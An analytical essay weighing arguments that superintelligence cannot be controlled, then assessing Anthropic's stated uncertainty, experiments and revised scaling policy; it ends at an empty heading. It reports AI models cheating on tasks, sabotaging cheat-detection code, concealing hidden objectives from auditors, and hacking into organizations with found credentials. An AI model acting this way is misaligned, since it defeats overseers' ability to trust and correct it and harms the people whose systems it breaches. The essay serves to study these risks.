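Nobody can show that superintelligence is uncontrollable by testing methods of control one at a time, because somebody can always propose another. The case for impossibility therefore has to rest on general arguments. Three of these, based on the theory of computation, the meaning of control, and natural selection, have drawn detailed replies. Anyone who has inquired seriously into long-run controllability and still says "we don't know" should be able to explain why these arguments leave the question open, while those who expect control to succeed should be able to say where the arguments fail.

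### A program that checks for harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) starts from a result Alan Turing proved in 1936. Some computer programs finish and others run forever. Turing showed that no program can correctly determine, in finite time and for every program and input, whether that program will finish on that input. Mathematicians call this question the halting problem, and Turing's proof makes it what they call undecidable.

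Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as a program *R* that takes the state of the world, *D*, as input and acts on the world according to its output. To contain the machine, a control program must stop *R* whenever running it would harm people, and let it run otherwise. The control program therefore needs a checker, Harm(*R*, *D*), that always finishes and gives the right answer. The proof that no such checker exists has five steps.

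1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*.
2. Write a program called HaltHarm, which first runs *T* on *I* and then runs HarmHumans, a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.
3. Running *T* on *I* harms nobody, because that computation has no contact with the outside world. If *T* runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches its second instruction. HaltHarm therefore harms people if and only if *T* finishes.
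4. Ask the checker whether HaltHarm is harmful when its input is *T* and *I*. "Yes" means that *T* finishes, and "no" means that it runs forever.
5. The checker has now solved the halting problem for an arbitrary program and input. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so the checker can't exist.

The proof is valid, and its core is older than the paper. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice showed that no general procedure can decide whether a program has a given property, if the property concerns what the program does and some programs have it while others don't. People disagree about what the proof implies for real AI systems.

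The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) the month after the paper appeared. The response points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable, and researchers have proved that a whole operating system was correctly implemented. A developer could therefore try to build one AI whose properties it can prove, without needing a checker that works for all programs.

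Alfonseca and colleagues had tried to block this reply by assuming that a superintelligence can simulate any computation and that at least one of its possible operations harms people. On that assumption, even a single machine is unpredictable in general, because its input could include HaltHarm together with any *T* and *I*. They also doubt that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, could help. It works for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for train scheduling. They think a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change couldn't operate under such restrictions, because it would have powerful sensors and take in the state of the world.

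CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, and that the AI wouldn't need to run them because the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. This is persuasive. Turing noted that a person with paper and pencil can also carry out any computation, yet nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

The paper's definition of containment requires more than safety, since the control program must also let every harmless program run. Turing's theorem doesn't rule out a control program that blocks everything it can't prove harmless. Such a program would never let a harmful program through, but it would also stop many harmless ones. This would make it less useful, and a control program that blocked everything would be perfectly safe but worthless. Nobody knows how much a superintelligence could accomplish if it could run only what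 was proven harmless. The control program would also need an exact definition of harm, which is easy to write for a train signal but very hard to write for the world.

One of the paper's examples has since turned out to favor CSER. A busy beaver is a program of a given size that writes as many symbols as possible on a blank tape and then stops. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. Among programs with five internal states, the record holder since 1989 had written 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and Alfonseca and colleagues reported about 40 other programs that nobody had proved to run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every remaining five-state case with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed that the record holder was the five-state busy beaver. People can solve particular cases of an undecidable problem, though this one took decades, and a superintelligence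 would be far larger than a five-state program.

Each side concedes something to the other. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people safely run billions of programs without proof that they are harmless, but say it isn't obvious that the same confidence would be justified for superintelligence. CSER accepts that a system can be predictable in principle and still surprise everyone in practice. The theorem rules out a universal inspector that could certify any AI submitted to it. It leaves open whether anyone could build a controllable superintelligence, and CSER's reply doesn't show that anyone can.

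### Four senses of control

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, collects more than thirty definitions of the control problem and condenses them into the question of how people can stay safely in control while benefiting from an intelligence superior to their own. He then distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car responds when its passenger says "Please stop the car!"

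| Kind of control | What the car does | Yampolskiy's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of the highway | Literal obedience is unsafe, and some orders are impossible to obey |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the shoulder | Gives up some control for some safety and guarantees neither |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and pulls into a rest stop | Makes the same trade, with more left to the AI |
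| Delegated | Waits for no order and stops at the gym, because the passenger could use a workout | Leaves the AI in charge |

He argues against explicit control with a paradox modeled on "This sentence is false." Suppose someone gives an AI the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow an order. Either way, he says, it is not under control.

That refutes perfect obedience to every possible order, but long-run controllability requires much less. A soldier whose officer shouts "Disobey!" will be confused, but that isn't mutiny. An AI given such an order could report that it can't carry it out and wait for another one, while its operators remain able to correct it or switch it off.

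The objection to delegated control is stronger. Yampolskiy discusses a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the control problem, that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy replies that those people would differ from us, so the AI would be serving them instead of us. He also argues that an advisor with exactly our values would be of little use, and that one with better values would have to impose them on us. He is right that people do not control an AI that decides what is good for them, however well it treats them. But this is a reason to build something else, so his case depends on the two kinds of control in the middle of the table.

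For those, he describes a trade-off but offers no proof. He argues that as an AI becomes more capable, it becomes more autonomous and people have less control over it. He allows that people might find a balance at which the system was very beneficial and only somewhat risky, but he denies that safety and control can both be complete, with 100 percent certainty.

He supports this with impossibility results from other fields, including one by the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby about regulators that respond to errors. A thermostat, for example, detects that a room is too cold only after the temperature has dropped, so if it worked perfectly, it would lose the information it needs to work. Ashby concluded that such a regulator can never be 100 percent efficient. Thermostats still keep houses comfortable because people don't mind an error of half a degree. Whether a result like Ashby's matters for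 AI depends on how much error people could survive, which can't be determined from the theorem.

A more general reply is that results about the worst case need not hold for typical systems. The simplex method, which companies use for planning and scheduling, is usually fast on real problems but takes an astronomical number of steps on some contrived ones. Yampolskiy deliberately studies the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves easier cases for future work. He agrees that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is fully controllable.

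He answers that progress will eventually force people to face the worst case, that they will get only one attempt at it, and that partial safety is useless when extinction is possible. He has a point. Security engineers plan for the worst case because attackers look for it, and a superintelligence working against its overseers would do the same. But this comparison assumes the system is already hostile, which its designers would be trying to prevent.

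The demand for certainty also has more force over an indefinite period than over a single year. If every year carries the same chance *p* of an irreversible failure, the chance of lasting *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.001, that is 90 percent for a century and 37 percent for a thousand years, and it approaches zero after that. But the risk need not stay constant. If it started at 1 percent and halved every year, the chance of never failing would be about 98 percent. A system that is never perfectly safe is therefore certain to fail eventually only if the risk doesn't fall fast enough. Someone who expects control to last indefinitely should be able to say what would keep lowering the risk.

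Yampolskiy also reviews what others have said on both sides and finds no proof on either. The optimistic arguments he reviews give reasons for hope but come nowhere near a proof. The researcher Tobias Baumann put the chance of successful alignment, in a narrow sense, at about 90 percent, then lowered it to about 80 after considering other people's views. His reasons include that designers are free to choose an AI's goals and that only one approach has to work. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, holds that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence that the problem can't be solved.

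On the other side, Yampolskiy writes that nobody knows with any confidence whether the control problem is solvable, but concludes in the same paper that it is not. The two statements are compatible only if the conclusion is about complete control. He gives good reasons to doubt that anyone will achieve complete control, but much weaker reasons to think that adequate control is impossible.

### Selection among machine parts

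Remmelt Ellen, who writes on the limits of control, and his mentor, the philosopher Forrest Landry, argue that even a superintelligence that started out with good goals would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, through a process they call substrate-needs convergence. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of essays on the theory, limits the argument to AI that forms a self-sufficient machine ecosystem, one that can build and repair its own parts without people.

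Ellen's *Fundamental Controllability Limits* sets a low bar for safety, requiring only that conditions on Earth stay within the range humans need to survive. It uses "long term" to mean, in practice, more than a thousand years. The paper takes its definition of control from *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), where system A controls system B if A can influence B to bring about A's target states.

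Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* gives the clearest version of the argument, in nine steps. A self-sufficient AI would consist of a huge number of parts, such as chips, robots, factories and pieces of code. It would have to keep repairing and replacing them, and it would keep learning, so the parts would change in ways that no system could entirely foresee. Some changes would happen to make a part more likely to be maintained or copied, and such parts would spread whether or not anything intended it. Over time they would displace the parts that served the AI's original goals. Machines also need different conditions from living things. Chipmaking, for example, uses temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person. The environment would gradually change to suit the machines, and people would die as a side effect.

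An obvious objection is that a superintelligence would notice this happening and stop it. The fifth step is meant to rule that out by holding that resisting selection takes more control than any system could have. Ellen and several of his critics agree that the argument depends on this step. Petillo tries only to show that the theory is plausible, takes no position on whether it is true, and says that proving the step is beyond the essay's scope.

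The best reply to this argument relies on error correction. In the discussion of Ellen's *The Control Problem*, one commenter argues that an aligned superintelligence could design a successor with error-correcting codes so good that its copies would practically never become corrupted. Selection requires variation, and near-perfect copying would produce very little of it.

The arithmetic of error correction is encouraging. Suppose a machine stores an instruction in three places and follows the majority, and each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of corruption. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies fail, which has a probability of 3(0.01)²(0.99) + (0.01)³, or about 3 in 10,000. With five copies the probability is about 1 in 100,000, and adding more copies can make it as small as anyone likes.

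Ellen answers that this works for stored bits but not for the system as a whole. For a whole neural network or automated economy, it is unclear what counts as an error. Attackers can hide behavior in a network so that inspectors have no feasible way of finding it. Monitoring a piece of code takes more code than the piece itself contains, and the monitoring code must be monitored too. The effects may already have spread by the time an inspection is complete. The copies also may not be fully independent. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single flaw corrupts all the copies in the same way, adding more copies cannot bring the risk below 1 in 1,000.

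Critics also point out that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates. Errors in automated chip factories, for example, don't accumulate until everyone inside is dead, because people and machines notice and correct them. Ellen replies that a chip factory depends on human workers and a human economy, which would stop supporting a factory that killed too many people, and that self-sufficient machinery would not have this constraint. Another defender of the theory argues that controls fail wherever nobody thought to look, citing the door panel that came off a Boeing aircraft in flight after two earlier crashes had led to closer oversight.

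A very simple model helps to show what the two sides still disagree about. Suppose that in each cycle of repair and replacement a fraction *u* of the parts becomes self-serving, that self-serving parts multiply by a factor of 1 + *s* relative to the rest, and that overseers remove a fraction *d* of them. While such parts are rare, their share *x* changes from one cycle to the next according to

*x*(next) = (1 + *s*)(1 − *d*)*x* + *u*.

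Let *u* be one in a million and *s* be 10 percent. If the overseers remove 20 percent of the self-serving parts in each cycle, the share settles at about 8 in a million. If they remove only 5 percent, the share grows by 4.5 percent per cycle and passes 1 percent of all parts after about 140 cycles. The share levels off at a low level only if the removal rate is above about 9 percent.

Ellen and Landry have to show that for every possible design the removal rate will eventually fall below the line and stay there. They have a reason to expect this. The parts that escape detection are the ones that survive to multiply, so selection tends to lower *d*. But overseers can improve too, and none of the nine steps shows that they must fail. Petillo compares the problem to cancer, which the immune system usually suppresses but sometimes doesn't, and leaves open whether a superintelligence would do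 better or worse than the body.

The time scale also matters, because a danger a million years away would hardly affect decisions today. Landry has estimated that selection would destroy the living world in less than 500 years. The theory describes a plausible danger but hasn't established that the danger is unavoidable. It poses a bigger problem for optimists than for agnostics, because anyone confident of control over a thousand years needs a reason to think that the overseers will keep up.

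### When it is reasonable to leave a long argument unread

Ellen also complains that researchers have spent two decades on the control problem without checking whether it has a solution, much as inventors once tried to build perpetual motion machines. According to *The Control Problem*, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, had bet tens of millions of dollars on the assumption that a solution exists. Ellen suggests spending a few million on the possibility that none does. Yampolskiy likewise says that all safety research assumes the problem is solvable, although computer scientists normally check whether a problem can be solved before trying to solve it.

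Researchers can reasonably assume that a problem is solvable while they work on it, partly because their successes and failures are evidence about whether it is. But it is a mistake to present that assumption as a finding. A developer that cites its safety research as a reason to expect success should say what the research has found.

Critics complain that the argument takes too much work to check. Some have asked for a short, fully specified statement of it, or a toy model. Others object that Landry's work uses words such as "proof" in unusual senses and builds on his 517-page book of metaphysics. Ellen says he and his colleagues have since replaced the word "proof" with "formal reasoning." One critic who had asked for a complete formal argument later decided the request wasn't sensible, given the work involved, but still thought even an incomplete toy model would be a big help.

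When a reader of Petillo's essay asked for a link to the proof of the fifth step, Ellen replied that a proof in an unfamiliar formal language would look like squiggles on a whiteboard. In his experience, people who put in less than a fifth of the time he spends explaining the argument to them rarely get far enough to judge it. He also described a well-known researcher who did some light reading, found one claim that seemed obviously false, and dismissed the whole argument.

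A reader can often reasonably decline to study a long argument. She has to weigh how likely it seems, after a quick look, to be sound, how long checking it would take, and how much the answer would change what she does. A gap at the decisive step is an excellent reason to stop, because care over the other steps cannot fill it. Unfamiliar language is a weaker reason. Ellen mentions Kurt Gödel, whose incompleteness theorems required new methods, but that example partly counts against Ellen, because John von Neumann saw the importance of the first theorem almost as soon as he heard about it in 1930. Experts can check a very new idea quickly if its author states the premises and the conclusion exactly.

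One researcher may reasonably skip Landry's writings, but if every researcher assumes that somebody else has worked through them, the argument may never be evaluated fairly. Any large developer could easily afford to pay two specialists to spend a month on it. Anyone who declines to read it should say "I haven't studied that argument" and not "that argument has been refuted," and shouldn't count it among the objections they have answered.

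### What the international reports say

Governments can't work through every argument about AI either, so they have asked experts to assess the evidence. The main result is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). The countries that attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley in England commissioned the series. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of its advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and they had full discretion over the content. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, as Australia's Department of Industry notes in a summary updated in June 2026.

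The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that capabilities relevant to loss of control have improved in tests since the previous edition of January 2025. Some models can tell whether they are being tested or used for real, and some have learned to cheat on performance tests while hiding their plans to do so. According to the report, researchers lack detailed accounts of how a loss of control would unfold, and they can't say how likely an AI must be to undermine control before safeguards should be mandatory. The evidence is still insufficient to determine whether and how today's capabilities and tendencies would lead to a loss of control. Experts also differ widely over how likely such scenarios are, according to the account of the report in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

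Two documents from July 2026 do not settle the question either. A United Nations scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs released a preliminary report, and Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The panel added that clear evidence may reach governments too late for them to use it. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing loss-of-control risk among its priorities, which suggests that its contributors also regard the question as open.

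None of this bears directly on the three impossibility arguments. The *International AI Safety Report* examines whether present trends lead toward a loss of control, not whether control could last indefinitely. Bengio's remark that science can't guarantee safety is much weaker than Yampolskiy's claim that nobody ever will.

A text that many parties have to accept can also sound agnostic when none of its authors are. Suppose ten experts write a joint report. Five put the chance of losing control at 5 percent and five put it at 95 percent. All ten can sign the sentence "the likelihood remains uncertain," and their average estimate is 50 percent, although none of them believes that figure. The sentence reflects their disagreement, but a reader could easily mistake it for a finding that the evidence is balanced or missing. Negotiation can also remove the reasons for each estimate, since each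 side will object to the other's, and outsiders then have no arguments to examine.

The *International AI Safety Report* does better than this on evidence. It names specific gaps that other researchers could dispute or fill, and the experts' discretion over the content gave them some protection against pressure from governments. Its statement that experts disagree about likelihood is less informative, because it describes the experts rather than the risk. Publishing the range of their estimates and the premises behind their disagreement would be more useful. A developer that cites the report to support its own "we don't know" is relying on an inquiry that covers only the questions the report's experts examined.

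### Uncertainty as a condition for going ahead

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI, signed it.

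A person can sign the statement without believing that control is impossible. An optimistic agnostic can support the prohibition as a pause while the research is done, and a pessimistic one can support it expecting it never to end. Under the statement, uncertainty is a reason to wait, whereas a developer that says "we don't know" and keeps building treats uncertainty as compatible with going ahead.

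The condition is demanding because a consensus that superintelligence *will* be built controllably requires agreement that control is possible, that someone has an adequate method, and that people will use it in time. The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether a consensus exists. Opponents can object that scientists may need to study systems close to superintelligence to reach one, and that the prohibition might prevent anyone from building those systems. Supporters can cite the UN panel's warning that clear evidence may come too late.

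A dispute about who has the burden of proof underlies these arguments. When the commenter on *The Control Problem* proposed error-correcting codes, Ellen answered, "The burden of proof is on you," because the machinery could kill everyone. Yampolskiy also thinks anyone who claims AI is controllable must answer his case. Yudkowsky, in a passage Yampolskiy quotes, puts the burden on people who say safe AI is impossible. Their claim covers every possible design, so a single counterexample would refute it.

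These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a burden of proof can apply to a claim or to an action. Ellen has to support his claim that control is impossible, and the commenter has to support the claim that error correction would be enough. If both arguments fail, the question stays open, but a developer still has to either build or wait. The usual principle, which Clifford's shipowner violated, is that people who would expose others to a serious danger have to show that the danger is acceptably small.

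How small the chance of failure must be to justify building now depends on what is at stake. Let *p* be the chance that control fails, *B* the benefit of building now instead of waiting if control succeeds, and *L* the loss if it fails. Building now has a positive expected value only if (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pL*, that is, if *p* is less than *B*/(*B* + *L*). If the loss would be 99 times as great as the benefit, *p* has to be below 1 percent. Someone who thinks control is about as likely to fail as to succeed would then wait, and someone who says she has no idea what *p* is can't also claim that it is below 1 percent.

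People who want to go ahead can dispute each of these quantities. People may die during a delay whom faster medical research would have saved, which makes *B* larger. Some failures may be recoverable, which makes *L* smaller. If less careful rivals would build superintelligence anyway, one developer's restraint might not prevent the loss. A prohibition that applied to everyone would address that last objection if governments could enforce it, but whether they could is a separate question that computer scientists are not especially qualified to answer. An agnostic about control could reasonably support or oppose going ahead. But a developer that professes agnosticism and builds anyway has implicitly taken a view on all of these quantities, and the public is entitled to ask what that view is.

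## Anthropic: declared uncertainty about how hard alignment is

Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, said publicly in 2023 that it didn't know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, and it has gone on building more capable systems. The fullest account of its position is *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay on why the company expected rapid AI progress and how it planned to study alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

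### Three scenarios

Anthropic wrote that building safe advanced AI could be anything from very easy to impossible, and it divided that range into three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely sufficient. Anthropic's two examples were reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training favors the kind they prefer, and Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against a written list of principles. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, people can't control a system that is broadly more capable than they are, so they must not build one.

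The company had found even the near future of AI hard to predict, so it considered all three scenarios plausible and made it a top priority to find out which one is true. It planned to do this mostly by experiment, developing better ways to make AI safe and to measure how safe it is.

In Ferrari and Incurvati's terms, this is hesitant agnosticism. Their use of "optimistic" is easy to confuse with Anthropic's. Anthropic uses the word to describe how hard alignment is, whereas an optimistic agnostic expects research to settle a question, even if the answer is bad news. Anthropic expected research to help but didn't promise an answer. It made what it called a "big, risky bet" on interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network is computing by examining its internals. It also warned that signs of a pessimistic scenario might be sudden and hard to spot.

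The three scenarios are more precise than most corporate statements about risk, but they concern different questions. The optimistic one is about known methods, and the pessimistic one is about what is possible in principle. The intermediate one assumes that enough work will succeed but leaves open whether anyone will finish it in time. If control is possible but the necessary research takes thirty years longer than building superintelligence, none of the three fits well, although Anthropic briefly mentioned a "near-pessimistic" case in which people halt AI progress while safety research continues.

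The essay also does not specify how long a system has to remain safe. Anthropic therefore meets the first mark, precision, on how hard it is to build a safe system, but only partly meets it on long-run control.

### What would reveal the pessimistic scenario

According to Anthropic, if its efforts to make AI safer failed, that would be a key indicator that the problem is insoluble, and good measurements would let the company convince other people of this. Anthropic didn't say how many failures would be enough, over how many years, or in how capable a model.

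Success is also hard to interpret. Anthropic pointed out that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, because a model that passes hard tests may be either safe or clever enough to fake safety. An example with invented figures illustrates the problem. Suppose a reader considers the three scenarios equally likely, and a new model takes a demanding set of alignment tests. Its chance of passing is 0.9 in the optimistic scenario, 0.5 in the intermediate one, and 0.8 in the pessimistic one, because many models there would deceive the testers.

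| Scenario | Probability before the tests | Chance of passing | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.333 | 0.9 | 0.409 | 0.125 |
| Intermediate | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.227 | 0.625 |
| Pessimistic | 0.333 | 0.8 | 0.364 | 0.250 |

A pass is mostly evidence against the intermediate scenario and does little to distinguish between the other two. More tests of the same kind would add little, since a model that can deceive one set of testers can probably deceive the next. Better detection of deception would help a great deal, which is a good reason for the bet on interpretability. If interpretability cut the chance of a pass in the pessimistic scenario from 0.8 to 0.1, a pass would reduce that scenario's probability to about 0.07.

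By 2026 Anthropic was reporting trouble measuring its models' alignment. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on stress-testing alignment, as writing that alignment auditing "is starting to get really hard" and needs new techniques. In an October filing quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result."

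Anthropic could also tell the public how its view of the three scenarios has changed since 2023. Its February 2026 announcement of a revised safety policy doesn't mention them. Nolan reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. That estimate can't be converted into a probability for the pessimistic scenario, because people might also destroy themselves with AI they could have controlled.

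In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum asked Anthropic's staff to say in advance what evidence would make them leave, and whether the company would try to make everyone pause if it found more evidence that alignment is hard. Anthropic could answer the second question without revealing any secrets. Anthropic gets partial credit on the fourth mark, saying what would settle the matter, because it has named the right kind of evidence but not a result it would accept.

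### What the experiments have ruled out

Anthropic publishes much research that reflects badly on its own methods. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training program where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had taught it. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time.

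The researchers then applied standard RLHF with prompts that resembled ordinary chats. Afterward the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved on agentic tasks, where it acts on its own. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting was simpler and worked better. The model kept cheating, but its other misbehavior fell by 75 to 90 percent.

This result counts against the simplest form of the optimistic scenario, in which ordinary RLHF is enough. But the simple remedy suggests that the problem was fairly easy to fix in a model of that generation. The researchers gave the model knowledge of how to cheat and picked tasks that allowed it, so the 12 percent figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary models sabotage anything.

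A second study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), tested whether auditors can find a bad objective that a model is hiding. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used in its training, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams, which could inspect the model's internal workings and training data, found it. The fourth could only send the model messages and failed.

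The study shows that auditors with full access can sometimes uncover a hidden objective, which rules out the claim that trying is always hopeless. It also suggests that outside inspectors need more access than an ordinary customer has. But the researchers had created the objective themselves, in a model far less capable than a superintelligence. Hubinger's remark the following year suggests that success with one generation of models may not carry over to the next.

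The most striking evidence from 2026 came from accidents. In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three organizations during testing (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). By October, the number of models had risen to four (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). One of the models used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and read someone's personal information.

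The company said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. If so, the models pursued those tasks too aggressively, but they still crossed boundaries that the company wanted them to respect. A company that avoided examining its models' behavior would have been less likely to discover this, and a company about to sell shares would have had little reason to invent it.

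Some of Anthropic's inquiries have ended without a clear answer. Its February announcement (Anthropic, 2026) described trying to find out whether its models could help someone make biological weapons. The models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial to learn more. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

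That is grounded agnosticism, and it is a worrying sign for harder questions. If a laboratory trial of one specific danger can't keep up with new models, a study of how AI behaves over decades can't either.

Anthropic clearly meets the second mark for the models it has built, because it has evidence that rules something out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, assesses whether the company's current models might sabotage its work and finds no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals in them. Anthropic's evidence is much less relevant to long-run control.

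Anthropic has done less to answer arguments that don't depend on experiments. It did argue that alignment could be hard because people may be unable to judge a system that outthinks them, much as a chess novice can't easily detect a grandmaster's bad moves. It also argued that alignment could be easier because language models learn a lot about human values in their initial training, and larger models should learn more. But a system can know what people value without caring about it, as a con artist does.

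*Core views* doesn't discuss the impossibility arguments of Yampolskiy or of Alfonseca and colleagues, which were already public when it appeared. Anthropic preferred experiments because it thought researchers who relied on theory alone could easily fix on imaginary problems and miss real ones. That policy is sensible for improving known methods, but a company that calls the pessimistic scenario plausible should also say which arguments for it are strong. On the third mark, answering the strongest arguments, the essay is adequate on near-term difficulty and weak on long-run control.

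### The pledge to pause

It is harder to judge whether Anthropic acts like a company that might be in the pessimistic scenario. In 2023 it set itself a strict standard, writing that it should always assume this scenario was possible until it had sufficient evidence to the contrary. It also wrote that it planned to commit publicly to developing models past a certain level only if they could meet safety standards.

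It did so that September, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Semafor describes the rule as a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training a model that crossed a threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Such a rule suits an agnostic because doubt about a model's safety is enough to require a stop.

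Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the unilateral pledge. Anthropic gave three reasons. First, it often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold, which weakened its case for action by other companies and governments. Second, governments had moved slowly and now put competitiveness first. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the requirements planned for more capable models. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that protecting a model from theft by the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

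An executive gave TIME a blunter reason, saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead," as quoted by Semafor.

The first reason is the most revealing because it makes uncertainty an argument for a weaker rule. Under the old policy, uncertainty about whether a model had crossed a threshold was a reason for caution. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in such cases, including its protections against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025. It was able to implement those safeguards, but the pledge would have mattered most when it could not implement the necessary ones and had to stop in order to comply. The company withdrew the pledge before reaching that point.

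Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, so it was entitled to revise it. But a promise to stop is not reassuring if Anthropic can withdraw it when stopping looks likely to hurt the company.

The new policy improves on the old one in some respects. Anthropic now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and to grade its own progress toward public safety goals. It also lists separately what it will do on its own and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Readers can therefore learn more about the company's evidence than before, but the new policy does less to make the company stop in response to that evidence.

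### Calls to slow down

Anthropic has since asked for a way to slow AI development across the industry. In June 2026, co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced development so that alignment research could keep up. Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake, Quartz (2026) reports. In July, Amodei and several other founders joined more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies in signing "Pacing the Frontier," a statement that asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, according to Fortune (2026).

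Amodei went further on September 12, saying the industry needed to slow down. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Veiga reports that he also outlined a plan for companies and governments to keep increasingly capable models aligned with the commands and values of responsible people.

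Anthropic's official documents suggest that the company shares his concern but won't slow down alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October filing that the company would accept evaluators working inside it but would take the other steps in "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry did. He also concluded that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

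The filing is the S-1, which a company must submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares in the United States. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages. Anthropic warned investors that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models." It also admitted that its safeguards are incomplete, that people have circumvented them and that they may fail again, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

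Most of this is weak evidence of inquiry. Companies that leave a serious risk out of such a document can face lawsuits, so their lawyers include almost anything that might go wrong. The wording can also be evasive. Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and the passage ABC News quotes does begin "Concerns have been raised," leaving unclear whether the company shares them. The specific admissions are stronger evidence. The account of the four models' break-ins is too specific to have come from a lawyer's template. Anthropic also disclosed that its models increasingly do its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it.

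The filing also shows how expensive it would be for Anthropic to stop. Mills puts the company's computing commitments at $750 billion. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and missing certain obligations could trigger defaults elsewhere. These contracts make a long pause much harder to afford, though the company may have needed them to compete. Someone who takes the pessimistic scenario seriously should want to keep a pause affordable.

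### The critics

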